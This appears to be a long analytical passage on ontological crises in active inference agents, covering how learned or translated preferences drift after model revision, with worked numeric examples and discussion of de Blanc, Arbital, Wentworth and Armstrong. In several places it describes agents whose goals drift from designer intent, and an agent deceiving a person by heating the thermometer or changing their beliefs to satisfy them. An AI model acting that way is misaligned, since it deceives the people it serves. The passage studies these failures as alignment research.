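Testing the harder case would need few changes to AXIOM. In Bounce, a version of Pong, the agent scores by getting the ball past an opponent's paddle. The designer would replace the reward in the agent's planning with a preference over hidden states that gives a high prior probability to an object of type "ball" being behind the opponent. At step 5,000 every object changes colour. One group of agents keeps the preference as it was, and another carries it over by matching shapes. A third group plays for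 the reward, as AXIOM does now, to show how much of any drop in performance comes from relearning the game.

The equations predict that the first group will not recover. The ball still flies past the opponent, but the agent now classifies it as a new type, so in the agent's model the preferred state never occurs. The second group should do about as well as the third if the shapes are distinct. The colour change tests only the addition of states. To test merging, the designer would write the preference over a situation and compare agents that merge with agents that don't, as *AXIOM* already does for reward.

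The designer could run a similar test on the de novo agent. They could fix the list of goal states at the end of random play, stop the agent from deriving it again, and then apply the final merger with and without translating the list. In both experiments, the designer would measure success by the game's own score, which the agent would no longer see.

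## Simulations in which the preferences themselves are learned

The game-playing agents in *AXIOM* and *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* learned almost everything except what counted as a reward. Some other active inference agents learn their preferences too. They start with none and come to prefer whatever they experience most often. Such an agent can always work out a preference for a new state, so its goal is never undefined, but nothing keeps that goal from changing.

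### How an agent came to like holes

In the 2019 study *Active inference*, by Sajid, Ball and Friston, agents learned to seek holes or Frisbees on a frozen lake of nine squares. The Frisbee lies on square 6 or square 8 and the hole on the other, and an agent that reaches either one stays there. The agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative at the hole and neutral elsewhere.

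When the researchers set the preference themselves, they used 4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole. That agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100. An agent with no preferences averaged 50, because finding the hole and finding the Frisbee are equally informative about the lake.

The learning agent stores its preference as Dirichlet counts, starting at 1 for each score. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, give the update rule for agents of this kind:

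new count = old count + α × observation

The observation is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. If α is 1, one fall changes the counts for positive, neutral and negative scores from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2), which makes the hole twice as attractive as the Frisbee. After five falls, the preference for a negative score is 6/8.

Sajid, Ball and Friston ran this set-up ten times. Agents that kept falling into the hole learned to seek it, and agents that kept finding the Frisbee learned to seek that. In their description, the agent watches its own behaviour and concludes that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In another ten runs the agent also learned its likelihood, from starting counts of 5. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. (The paper describes the figure for these runs once as a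 preference for holes and once as a preference for the Frisbee.)

How much the agent's goal depends on luck is determined by how it picks its actions. Suppose it has only two options with equal ambiguity, one that always leads to the hole and one that always leads to the Frisbee. If it always takes the better option, its first visit fixes its goal permanently. If it uses the softmax, it chooses each place with probability proportional to that place's count. This process is called Pólya's urn, after a model in which each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. If both counts start at one, the agent's long-run share of visits to the hole is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

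A strong preference written by a designer isn't necessarily safer, if the agent can update it. Odds of 3,000 to 1 could be stored as counts of 3,000 and 1, which would withstand nearly 3,000 falls. They could also be stored as 1 and 1/3,000, and then one fall makes the hole slightly more attractive than the Frisbee. How much an agent wants something and how easily experience can change this are separate settings, and only the first is visible in C. (A hyperprior that forbids updating removes the problem.)

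The learned counts are also specific to a time step. The agent can reach square 6 or 8 in three moves, so it learns to prefer a neutral score for the first three steps and the hole or Frisbee at the fourth. If the lake turned out to be one square longer, like de Blanc's corridor, the agent would arrive one step later than its learned preferences specify.

### Preferences over states that nobody named

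Sajid and colleagues later extended the method, which they call Pepper, to agents that take images as input. A neural network first learns a model of the world. The researchers then freeze the model and let only the preferences change, either over reward signals or over the model's hidden states. The second option is more interesting here because the hidden states are themselves learned, so no designer could have written a sensible C for them by hand.

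Pepper was tested on a larger frozen lake with no reward on any square, over 50 episodes and ten random seeds, with the map changing at different rates. Exploration was measured as the greatest distance from any position on one path to the nearest position on another.

With a fixed map, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small area and grew steadily more confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they took long paths and explored the most. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring, as they had with the fixed map. They had learned to prefer two hidden states and walked directly to one of two places, whatever the map looked like. Preferences over rewards varied less, because most squares were neutral and the agents mostly learned to prefer neutral squares.

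The results were odder in a three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles, where the signal was 1 on red and 2 on green. Agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, and one that started next to a wall would stay there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to how quickly wall sightings accumulated, the small number of possible states and a model that predicted the room well.

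This is close to the dark room objection. Preferences were supposed to keep an agent out of the dark room, but an agent that learns its preferences from what it observes can learn to prefer staying there.

Pepper doesn't test what happens when the hidden states change, because its model is frozen. In a more relevant experiment, Sajid and colleagues removed the accumulated counts, and the agents became consistently exploratory. An agent that cleared its counts after restructuring its model would presumably also explore, then settle on a new preference that might not resemble the old one.

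### Preferences inferred from a record

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, build preference learning into the definition of an agent. Their agent has a prediction model, which covers what will happen if it acts in a certain way, and a preference model, which covers what it would like to happen. At each step it begins with "preferential inference", working out its preferences over future states and outcomes from everything it has observed and done so far. It then makes predictions for each course of action and scores them:

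G(a) = E[ ln Q(s | a, history) − ln Q(s, o | history) ]

The first term comes from the prediction model and the second from the preference model. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) contains an earlier version of the same procedure.

A preference can depend on history without being learned. Suppose the heating agent's preference model gives a cold room a 0.8 probability of being warm at the next step, and a warm room a 0.95 probability of staying warm. The target then moves between 0.8 and 0.95 as the agent learns whether the room is cold or warm, but the designer chose both numbers. If the 0.8 instead comes from counts that the agent updates, a broken heater will lower the target, as it did when the preference was stored as counts of 9 and 1.

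Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues say that a user can encode an agent's goals explicitly in its world model, and present this as a route to safe decisions. They are right if the agent uses its history only to work out where it stands under a fixed preference model. If it also uses its history to retrain that model, the user has set only the agent's initial goals, which learning can then change.

Their scheme does avoid the conflict that Champion and colleagues found between the preference over readings and the preference over states. The two models must agree wherever they overlap, for instance on the likelihood, so the preference over readings is always the one that the preference over states implies. The drawback is that relearning the likelihood changes which readings the agent prefers.

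An agent can also learn preferences from somebody else's behaviour. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) trained a network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert play to predict which observation an expert would bring about next, given the present one. Learning preferences this way helps when the way to a goal first leads away from it. In the MountainCar task, a weak car has to reverse up one slope to gather enough speed to reach the flag on the other, so a preference for being near the flag misleads it at first.

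Shin and colleagues report that the learned preference beat a fixed preference for the goal position, most clearly in MountainCar. The comparison is hard to check because their text and table number the conditions differently. Their method did better than one standard technique for inferring rewards from behaviour, but copying the expert did about as well as their method in MountainCar and better in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole. Shin and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively simple and the learning as unstable.

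Here the agent learns its preferences from recordings of an expert, so its own accidents don't set its goal. It would learn to seek holes only if the expert had jumped into them.

### What a preference does to learning

On the lake, the agent stopped exploring once it had formed a preference. A preference fixed in advance by a designer can also stop exploration, as it did in the nine-square grid that Torresan and colleagues used. Their four types of agent had either hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one square, or soft goals, which spread it according to distance from the target, each with or without intermediate goals for the steps along the way. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six lead from the starting corner to the opposite one.

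| Goal | Intermediate goals | Agents that reached the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Nearly all, with lapses in several episodes after the seventeenth |
| Soft | No | At least six in most episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 |
| Hard | No | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

Agents with intermediate goals settled on one route, while agents without them made more mistakes but found all six routes and so learned more about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge would help if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

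They also explain why agents with only a final goal kept choosing routes that failed. For example, a hard goal might put a probability of 0.92 on the corner square and 0.01 on each of the other eight (these numbers are invented). On a familiar, successful route, the agent is certain to be on the wrong square for three steps, at a risk of 4.6 each, and then on the right one, at 0.08, for a total of 13.9. On a route it has hardly tried, it may think all nine squares equally likely at every step. The risk is then 1.9 per step, or 7.6 in total, so the agent prefers the route it hardly knows. With an intermediate goal for each square on the familiar route, that route's total drops to 0.3, and the agent prefers it instead.

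The agents often reached the corner anyway. Another term in the calculation penalised unfamiliar routes. The agents chose each move by summing the probabilities of all routes that began with it.

When an agent revises its model by adding states, it hasn't yet learned the transitions from them, so an agent with a hard final goal may be drawn to the new states merely because it doesn't know where they lead. Intermediate goals would protect it from this, but each one specifies a state that a later revision could remove. Soft goals based on distance have an advantage because the same rule gives a preference to any new square whose position the agent knows.

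### Re-estimating a goal in new states

The designer can fix a preference over readings and have the agent derive its preferred states from it. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* mentions this option, which uses the probability of each state given each outcome. In the heated room, suppose the preference for a high reading is 0.8, as before, and warm and cold rooms are equally common. The room is then warm with probability 0.82 given a high reading and 0.11 given a low one, so the preference for a warm room is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.68.

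The agent now splits "warm" into two equally common states, "heated" and "sunlit", which give high readings 95% and 85% of the time. The same calculation gives "heated" a probability of 0.35, "sunlit" 0.33 and "cold" 0.32. The warm states still total 0.68, and every state gets a probability without a translation map or a default value.

The calculation also uses how common each state is. If the house is cold 90% of the time, two thirds of high readings come from cold rooms, because the thermometer is not very accurate. The agent's preference is then 0.27 for a warm room and 0.73 for a cold one. It now prefers cold rooms because it has mostly been in them, even though the designer's preference over readings hasn't changed.

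An agent that learns its preferences from counts can re-estimate them by replaying its old observations through the new model. Suppose the replay yields 60 heated rooms, 20 sunlit and 20 cold. If each type starts with one count, the preferences are 0.59, 0.20 and 0.20. The heater then breaks, and the next 100 rooms are cold. The preference for a cold room rises to 0.60 and that for a heated room falls to 0.30, so the goal has reversed even though it was well defined throughout.

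Recordings of an expert would be a better source of preferences, because the agent can reinterpret them after each revision without mixing in its own bad outcomes. But the recordings show only what the expert brought about, so the agent must still infer what the expert wanted. If the recordings came from summer, for example, they would show mostly sunlit rooms, and the agent might leave the heater off in winter.

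### Adaptation or loss

Sajid, Ball and Friston regard such changes as adaptation. *Active inference* counts an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it, whatever an outside observer thinks of the result. On this view, the agent's ultimate goal is to persist as the kind of thing it is, which hole-seeking agents do. The paper also argues that agents learn to prefer outcomes they can achieve, so these preferences support their viability in that environment.

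For anyone who built the agent to fetch Frisbees, the same result is a failure. De Blanc's argument that builders care about what an agent does to the world implies this view, though he wasn't writing about learned preferences. Torresan and colleagues are also closer to this view, because they hold that agents need a signal guiding them towards what their designers intended. Sajid, Ball and Friston themselves accept that "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable when the problem is to maximise a reward specified in advance. Sajid and colleagues say that Pepper, by giving up the reward function, removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent, and that the method would be unsuitable for autonomous vehicles unless somebody first established precise preferences under supervision.

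The disagreement is mostly about the agent's purpose. The hole-seeking agent did not lose a goal, because it started with equal counts and so had no goal at first. The update rule implies that experience can also replace a goal the designer supplied, but these experiments didn't test that.

The adaptation view has its own weakness, because almost any stable behaviour passes its test, including staring at a wall. Whether an outcome is achievable also tells us less about whether it keeps an agent viable than Sajid, Ball and Friston suggest. An animal can easily fall through a hole in the ice, but one that learned to prefer doing so would soon die.

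## Arguments over whether and how goals should be preserved

The dispute over the hole-seeking agent was about what an agent ought to want. De Blanc's agent still wants what it always wanted but can't find it in its new model. Arguments about ontological crises often conflate these two problems, although solving one may not help solve the other.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* gives examples that separate the question of whether a goal still refers to anything from the question of whether the agent should keep it. In one, a devout Christian helps the poor because it is a biblical command, and then loses her faith. She still knows who the poor are, so her goal refers to the same people as before. She has to decide whether to go on helping them, and she may well do so for a new reason, such as common decency. The thesis also describes a system with the goal of locating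 someone's sister, when that person has no sister. This goal refers to nobody, so the system can't achieve it even if it keeps the goal.

### Denying that there is a crisis

An ontological crisis can occur only if an agent replaces one ontology with another. An agent never does this if its beliefs, its goal and every hypothesis it can entertain are written in a single ontology. It either explains new findings in its old terms or, if those terms are too limited, becomes more and more confused. Its goal stays well defined in both cases. On this view, de Blanc found a fault in agents that switch ontologies, and the remedy is to avoid building agents that do.

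*Ontology identification*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, works through what such an agent might do. (The Tartu thesis credits the entry to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who started the site.) The agent has unlimited computing power and the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It can only consider universes made of classical atoms, which have no parts. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the simplest explanation left to it is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam.

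The agent then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Nobody can say what this would lead it to do in our universe, but there is no reason to expect it to produce diamonds. The goal's definition hasn't changed, but it is no longer connected to anything the designer cared about. So the no-crisis argument is correct about the agent but offers the designer little reassurance.

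The entry adds that such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but values all universes made of them equally. This is true for an ordinary expected utility maximiser, but not in active inference, where a flat prior preference still influences behaviour.

Suppose the agent that prefers a warm room to a cold one by 17 to 1 now gives its old structure a probability of 1% and a new structure 99%. It has a flat preference over the new states and averages its scores across the two structures. Heating is certain to warm the room, waiting is certain to leave it cold, and both have the same ambiguity. The old preference gave heating an advantage of 2.83 nats. That advantage is now 0.03 nats, so the agent heats 50.7% of the time instead of 94.4%. An expected utility maximiser would still heat every time, because it acts on any difference, however small. The active inference agent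 would give up heating for an extra 0.03 nats of information, and its flat preference over the new states favours actions with unpredictable results.

Active inference might avoid this by starting with a prior over every structure the agent might ever need. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues come close to proposing this. They treat the model's structure as something the agent infers, and hold that a Bayesian network can express any process that generates data. With a broad enough prior, discovering a fifth place in the corridor would only move probability from one structure to another, and the agent would never need a new ontology.

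A designer has to decide where to write the goal. In AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable program, the only place is the reward channel. *Ontology identification* points out that a program can predict a webcam perfectly without containing anything labelled "diamond". It might even work by simulating a civilisation whose inhabitants guess what the webcam will show next. The entry suggests a narrower range of hypotheses, such as dynamic Bayesian networks. These are causal models, so a designer can at least refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond.

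Discrete active inference models are already dynamic Bayesian networks, which gives the theory an initial advantage. That advantage may be small, because a network might be able to represent the environment naturally only by simulating some other program, and the cause of the picture would then be hidden inside the simulation. Even in a network without this problem, learned states have no labels to show what they represent.

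A designer could write C over outcomes, which every structure shares, and accept that a reading is only a proxy. Or the designer could supply a separate C for each structure. That would mean doing de Blanc's translation in advance, for more structures than anyone could list. The designer could also give the agent a description and let it search its model for whatever fits. The entry, for example, describes carbon as a thing made of six each of three smaller parts and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent could repeat the search after every revision, much as the de novo agent found its rewarded states again.

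But that description mentions the parts of an atom, so only someone who knew about protons could have written it. The entry concedes that the designer must understand the model well enough to guess how diamond would appear in it. A prior over all structures therefore prevents a crisis for the agent only if the designer has already worked out how the goal carries over to the new model.

### One model with some of the values missing

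In the last section of his paper, de Blanc sketches an alternative to his map. His agents are uncertain both about which model is right and about which state the world is in under that model. He suggests removing this distinction by giving the agent one large model. The designer would assign utilities to only some of its states, and the agent would generalise to the rest.

This approach is attractive because it turns a crisis into an ordinary problem of filling in missing values from known examples. The agent can also record how unsure it is about each value it fills in, which the map from the corridor does not do.

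Combining the models helps little in the corridor example. The combined model would have nine states, four from the short corridor and five from the long one, with utilities on the first four. No action leads from one group to the other, because walking along a corridor doesn't change its length. The agent would still have to notice that the right end of the long corridor resembles the right end of the short one, and finding that resemblance was the sole purpose of de Blanc's map.

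The idea does better where old and new states share a feature that the agent can use for comparison. In the heated room, suppose the designer gives a warm room a preference of 0.8 and a cold one 0.2, and the agent fills in the rest by drawing a straight line through the two log preferences. (This rule is invented, and de Blanc does not propose one.)

| State | Chance of a high reading | Log preference | Who set it |
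|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20% | −1.61 | Designer |
| Sunlit | 85% | −0.32 | Agent |
| Warm | 90% | −0.22 | Designer |
| Heated | 95% | −0.12 | Agent |
| On fire | 100% | −0.03 | Agent |

The values for sunlit and heated rooms look sensible, but the agent also prefers a burning room to a warm one, by about 1.2 to 1. The designer's two examples provide no evidence against this preference, but a curve that bends downwards past 95% would fit those examples just as well.

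The agent correctly identifies that the room is on fire, but it has no indication that its goal was never meant to apply in such a case. The straight line extends the goal to it anyway, although no one considered whether it should.

### Finding what plays the old role

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes a hypothetical species that wants the outside world to be warm and would not be satisfied by merely feeling warm. Then their scientists prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Some of the creatures despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat, only moving particles. Others reply that heat is real and made of moving particles, just as a sock is real and made of thread.

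The essay supports the second group's view. It argues, as an explicitly normative claim, that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Its main examples are moral responsibility, happiness and rightness, which can all seem to vanish when someone learns that brains are made of neurons.

The argument for the default compares three agents. One is confused about heat and knows it. Another has erased all its feelings about warmth. The third has attached those feelings to kinetic energy. The last two are both consistent, so the confused agent can't use consistency to choose which of them to become. Arbital appeals instead to the confused agent's intuitions that it would be strange to demand that physics contain a human concept at its lowest level, and stranger to end up valuing nothing because it doesn't.

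That is persuasive to a human being, but an active inference agent may have no such intuitions, so somebody has to build in the default before the crisis. Minimising free energy is another form of consistency, and an agent with a flat preference can do it as well as any other. If C is open to model comparison, the comparison may even favour erasing it, as when ten readings from a cold room gave the flat prior an advantage of 5.2 nats.

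The essay's default is also incomplete when something the agent treated as one thing turns out to be two. Suppose the species had always counted the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth. After learning that they are different, it might decide that both are valuable, or it might stop valuing the heat of peppers. If C holds the goal, even deciding that both are valuable doesn't settle whether to split the old probability between them or give each the full amount.

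*Ontology identification* considers an agent that has learned about neutrons and must decide whether carbon-14, which is chemically like ordinary carbon but heavier, counts towards diamond. The entry compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know all the facts about chimpanzee brains and still face that question, because it is about how much to care about chimpanzees. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would settle it implicitly. What an old goal refers to and what the agent ought to value are therefore distinct questions. A programmer can settle both with a single line of code, and the translation map won't show that this has happened.

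It is sometimes better to return to the feeling behind a goal than to preserve the goal itself. Someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have concluded that the fluid was what mattered. Rescuing that theory would mean looking for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. According to Arbital, it is more sensible to drop the theory and start again from the original feeling about warmth. The same would apply to a believer who held that goodness is whatever God commands.

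An agent that derived its preferred states, C, from rewarding outcomes can discard them and derive new ones. If the designer wrote C directly over hidden states, the agent has nothing more basic from which to derive new preferences. It is then like the essay's aliens, who are born obeying a Hive Queen and begin to suspect that she isn't omniscient. They might settle for a queen who knows a lot, though according to the essay they would more probably ask her what to do. For the agent, the equivalent is asking its designer.

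Going back and discarding every value that ever rested on a factual mistake has its own risk, since it might mean discarding opposition to slavery. The essay observes that Christian theology seems to have helped create that opposition, through the belief that God made all souls equal. It lists several rules for deciding which moral theories to keep, but doesn't recommend one.

A reader's comment below the essay objects that heat as people experience it is basic, and that disordered kinetic energy is just a model. A designer who agreed would define the goal in terms of sensations. But the essay had already ruled that out by supposing that the species wants the world itself to be warm, and an agent whose goal was only to have certain sensations might again use a match to produce them.

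### When nothing in the world corresponds

Heat, at least, turned out to be real. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a more general difficulty, stated in its subtitle, "Human Values Are A Function Of Humans' Latent Variables". People care about things that they infer but never observe, and those things are variables in their models of the world.

The post opens with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world about equal to one without a genocide, although they would certainly prefer the second. They value the actual state of the world and use their estimate of it only to judge which world is better.

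A photograph of a laid table doesn't show whether the glasses are clean, which is a problem for the advice to specify a robot waiter's goal with one. The designer could instead write "clean" as a hidden state, but the goal would then depend on the agent's model having a state that means what the designer means by "clean".

Some hidden variables correspond to nothing in the world. Suppose a family wants an agent to look after an old house so that its former owner's ghost will be at peace. The agent's model has a variable for the ghost with three values, "at peace", "troubled" and "absent", and C gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the agent becomes certain that there are no ghosts, it predicts "absent" whatever it does, so every action has a risk of ln 10, or about 2.3. Equal risks cancel in the softmax, so this goal stops affecting what the agent does.

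This is better engineering than a crash, since nothing becomes infinite and the agent's other goals work as before. But the agent stops looking after the house. The family might have wanted the house looked after anyway, out of respect for the dead man or because they like it, just as the former believer went on helping the poor. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* notes that people usually have several reasons for an attitude. Someone who objects to stealing may have been robbed, dislike dishonesty and fear the police, so losing one reason rarely changes their mind. C stores none of these reasons, so an agent that has only C will drop a goal whose stated object has disappeared.

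Natural latents are the most promising answer to the pointers problem, but they work much better for a concept like warmth than for one like ghosts, which may have no counterpart in the agent's revised model. They also don't settle what the agent should do for the family once it has correctly concluded that no counterpart exists.

### Several ways to extend a concept

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about ontological crises since 2011, treats them as extreme cases of a common phenomenon he calls model splintering, in which a concept that worked well in a coarse model corresponds to several different things in a finer one. In the interview AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the host asks whether he means only discoveries about how the world works or also cases where someone goes to a new place and things are slightly different. Armstrong answers that they all lie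 on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end.

If he is right, designers can study the problem without waiting for new physics. According to *ontology identification*, too, an agent will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what they are made of. Active inference agents already make changes of this kind in arcade games, through pruning and merging. The continuum is less reassuring as a guide to whether a method will handle larger changes, since one that copes with a repainted room might still fail when the agent's model no longer includes atoms.

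Armstrong says on AXRP that there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept to new cases, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture. De Blanc's method, by contrast, always returns one map. Armstrong's point suggests that an agent should keep several versions of its goal until it has grounds to choose between them.

An agent that holds its goals as probabilities can go wrong in how it combines them. In the burning room example, the agent might have two candidate preferences that it thinks are equally likely to be what the designer meant, one in which hotter is always better and another in which fire is terrible.

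| | Heated | On fire | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average of the logarithms, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Averaging the probabilities is what a Bayesian would normally do with two rival distributions. The result prefers a burning room to a cold one by five to one, because approval from one candidate is enough to keep a state's probability high. Averaging the logarithms treats the candidates as utilities, and it prefers the cold room by a little over two to one, since the second candidate's horror of fire now counts in full. Both averages put the heated room first, so the difference shows only when the heater is broken, which is about when it would matter. (The numbers are invented and the effect is general: a mixture of priors is forgiving, and an agent that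 is supposed to be cautious about its goal needs the other rule.)

An agent could also ask someone which meaning was intended. *Ontology identification* prefers this to optimising a probabilistic mixture of the possible meanings, especially when they call for different plans. Active inference agents already seek information, which could help here, but in most of them C is fixed and known, so an answer about what C should have been has no informational value. To give it value, a designer would have to add the choice between the candidate meanings to the model as a hidden variable. With two equally likely candidates, a clear answer would then provide ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

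Asking the programmers doesn't entirely avoid the problem either, because the agent needs a concept of its programmers to consult them, and a revision may break that concept too. The entry describes a hypothetical agent whose instructions say that programmers are made of carbon atoms, but which can find only quantum fields. A small revision is unlikely to break the concept in this way. It would make sense to tie the concept of a programmer to as many independent observations as possible.

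An agent whose goals have changed only slightly is hard to detect, which is a reason for caution however often crises happen. An agent that lost all understanding of the world, as LessWrong's entry on the subject points out, would pose no threat.

### Borrowing somebody else's preferences

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose that an agent infer the preferences in another person's world model and act to satisfy them, so that nobody has to write those preferences into the agent. They describe this as taking the other's perspective and distinguish it from approaches that put safeguards around behaviour. They illustrate it with a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which they interpret as an instruction to act cautiously and minimise the ill-being of others.

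One strength of the proposal is that the goal no longer has to survive in the agent's own ontology. The agent can revise its model of physics repeatedly, provided that its model of the person still contains "warm" and "cold". The person also remains available to say whether a sunlit room would do, which a table of probabilities cannot settle.

The agent still has to connect the person's states to something, such as the person's beliefs or its own knowledge. Suppose the person prefers a warm room with probability 0.8, initially thinks the room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and relies on the mediocre thermometer. The agent considers holding a match to the thermometer. After seeing a high reading, the person will believe with probability 0.82 that the room is warm. If the agent scores its action by what the person will believe, the risk is 0.001, which is nearly perfect, but if it uses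 its own knowledge that the room is cold, the risk is 1.61.

Wentworth's argument supports the second score, because people value the actual state of the room. To calculate that score, the agent has to translate its own states ("heated", "sunlit", "cold room with a match under the thermometer") into the person's two states, and it needs a new translation whenever it revises its model. The preferences are expressed in the person's ontology, but the facts that would satisfy them are described in the agent's, so de Blanc's problem recurs with the person's concepts in place of the agent's old ones.

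The same connection is central to a recent discussion of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong language model trains on labels produced by a weaker one. abramdemski (2025) writes in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* that a naive Bayesian perspective makes it tempting to imagine the strong model as containing the weak one. If an agent's model did contain the person's, translating between them would only require looking things up.

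That picture fits "heated" and "sunlit", which divide "warm" into smaller categories without changing its boundaries, but not "sunny" and "overcast", which can each apply to both warm and cold rooms. An agent might also represent the person's model only as a belief about how the person thinks, without using any of those concepts to think about rooms. It could then predict every word the person says about warmth and still have to work out which rooms the words apply to.

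In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, the AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad takes a more optimistic view. He says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models seem to have gone from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. From about 2016 to 2023, he believed that strategic and moral ability could develop separately. He thinks what he has seen since then is far more probable under the view he held before 2012, that a mind superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality.

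If Davidad is right, both problems become easier. "Good" would have a counterpart in any sufficiently capable model, and people could to some extent trust an agent that understood it to judge which of its old goals to keep. His evidence is hard to assess because a model that mirrors human values and one that understands goodness will agree on every case that people have already judged correctly. Their answers would differ only where human opinion is mistaken, and there people would struggle to tell which answers were right. The argument also concerns language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the active inference agents in the published simulations learn from thermometers, mazes and arcade screens, which contain very little about goodness.

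A person's preferences change, partly because their own ontology does. Under the roadmap, an agent that keeps its model of the person up to date will follow those changes, so it continues to serve the person's preferences without preserving any particular goal. For the family with the haunted house, this is probably what everyone would want. It is less attractive if the agent can influence the person's beliefs, since changing someone's mind might then be the easiest way to satisfy them.

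### Whether a closed model can acquire new goals

The concerns so far have been about goals changing when they shouldn't. *Active Inference and Psychology of Goals* argues instead that active inference cannot account for how human goals grow and develop, mainly because its generative model is closed. The paper traces this limitation to what it calls an ontological constraint, which comes from outside the system and which it finds in all mechanistic models.

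The paper treats the problem as metaphysical. In a substance metaphysics, things exist first and then enter into relations. In a process metaphysics, relations help make things what they are, so a person's goals are partly constituted by the life they are part of, and both develop together. A model that lists its variables and then connects them cannot represent this circularity, so the paper recommends starting from processes.

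Structure-learning agents add new states to their models, for example one for cats or for an unvisited room, so these models are open if "closed" means having a fixed list of states.

A defender of the critique can answer that the agent may change its structure, but only to another one in a fixed space that somebody defined. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues define that space as Bayesian networks. But a fixed space can still leave room for new goals, just as people write new books in English with a fixed alphabet. The space limits what an agent can represent only if some goals that people develop lie outside it, and the critique would need to produce an example.

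Critics of active inference have a stronger case when they question where new goals come from. Structure learning explains how an agent comes to represent a cat, but not why it would want one. The published mechanism for acquiring preferences mostly counts what has happened, which is how agents came to like holes in the ice and grey walls. People do sometimes grow fond of what they are used to, but they also take up the violin or conclude that they have been treating someone badly, and neither looks much like counting. Active inference can therefore produce goals that nobody wrote down, but the critics are right that it does little to explain what would make one of them an improvement.

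Some researchers want agents that develop goals of their own. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* discusses these "open-ended intelligences", whose designers don't specify a goal and expect any goals that emerge to change. The thesis argues that ontological crises still matter for such an agent, even though nobody intends its goals to last, because it needs a working connection from its goals to its actions and their results while its models change. If a revision scrambles what a goal meant, the agent can no longer decide, for a reason, whether to give that goal up.
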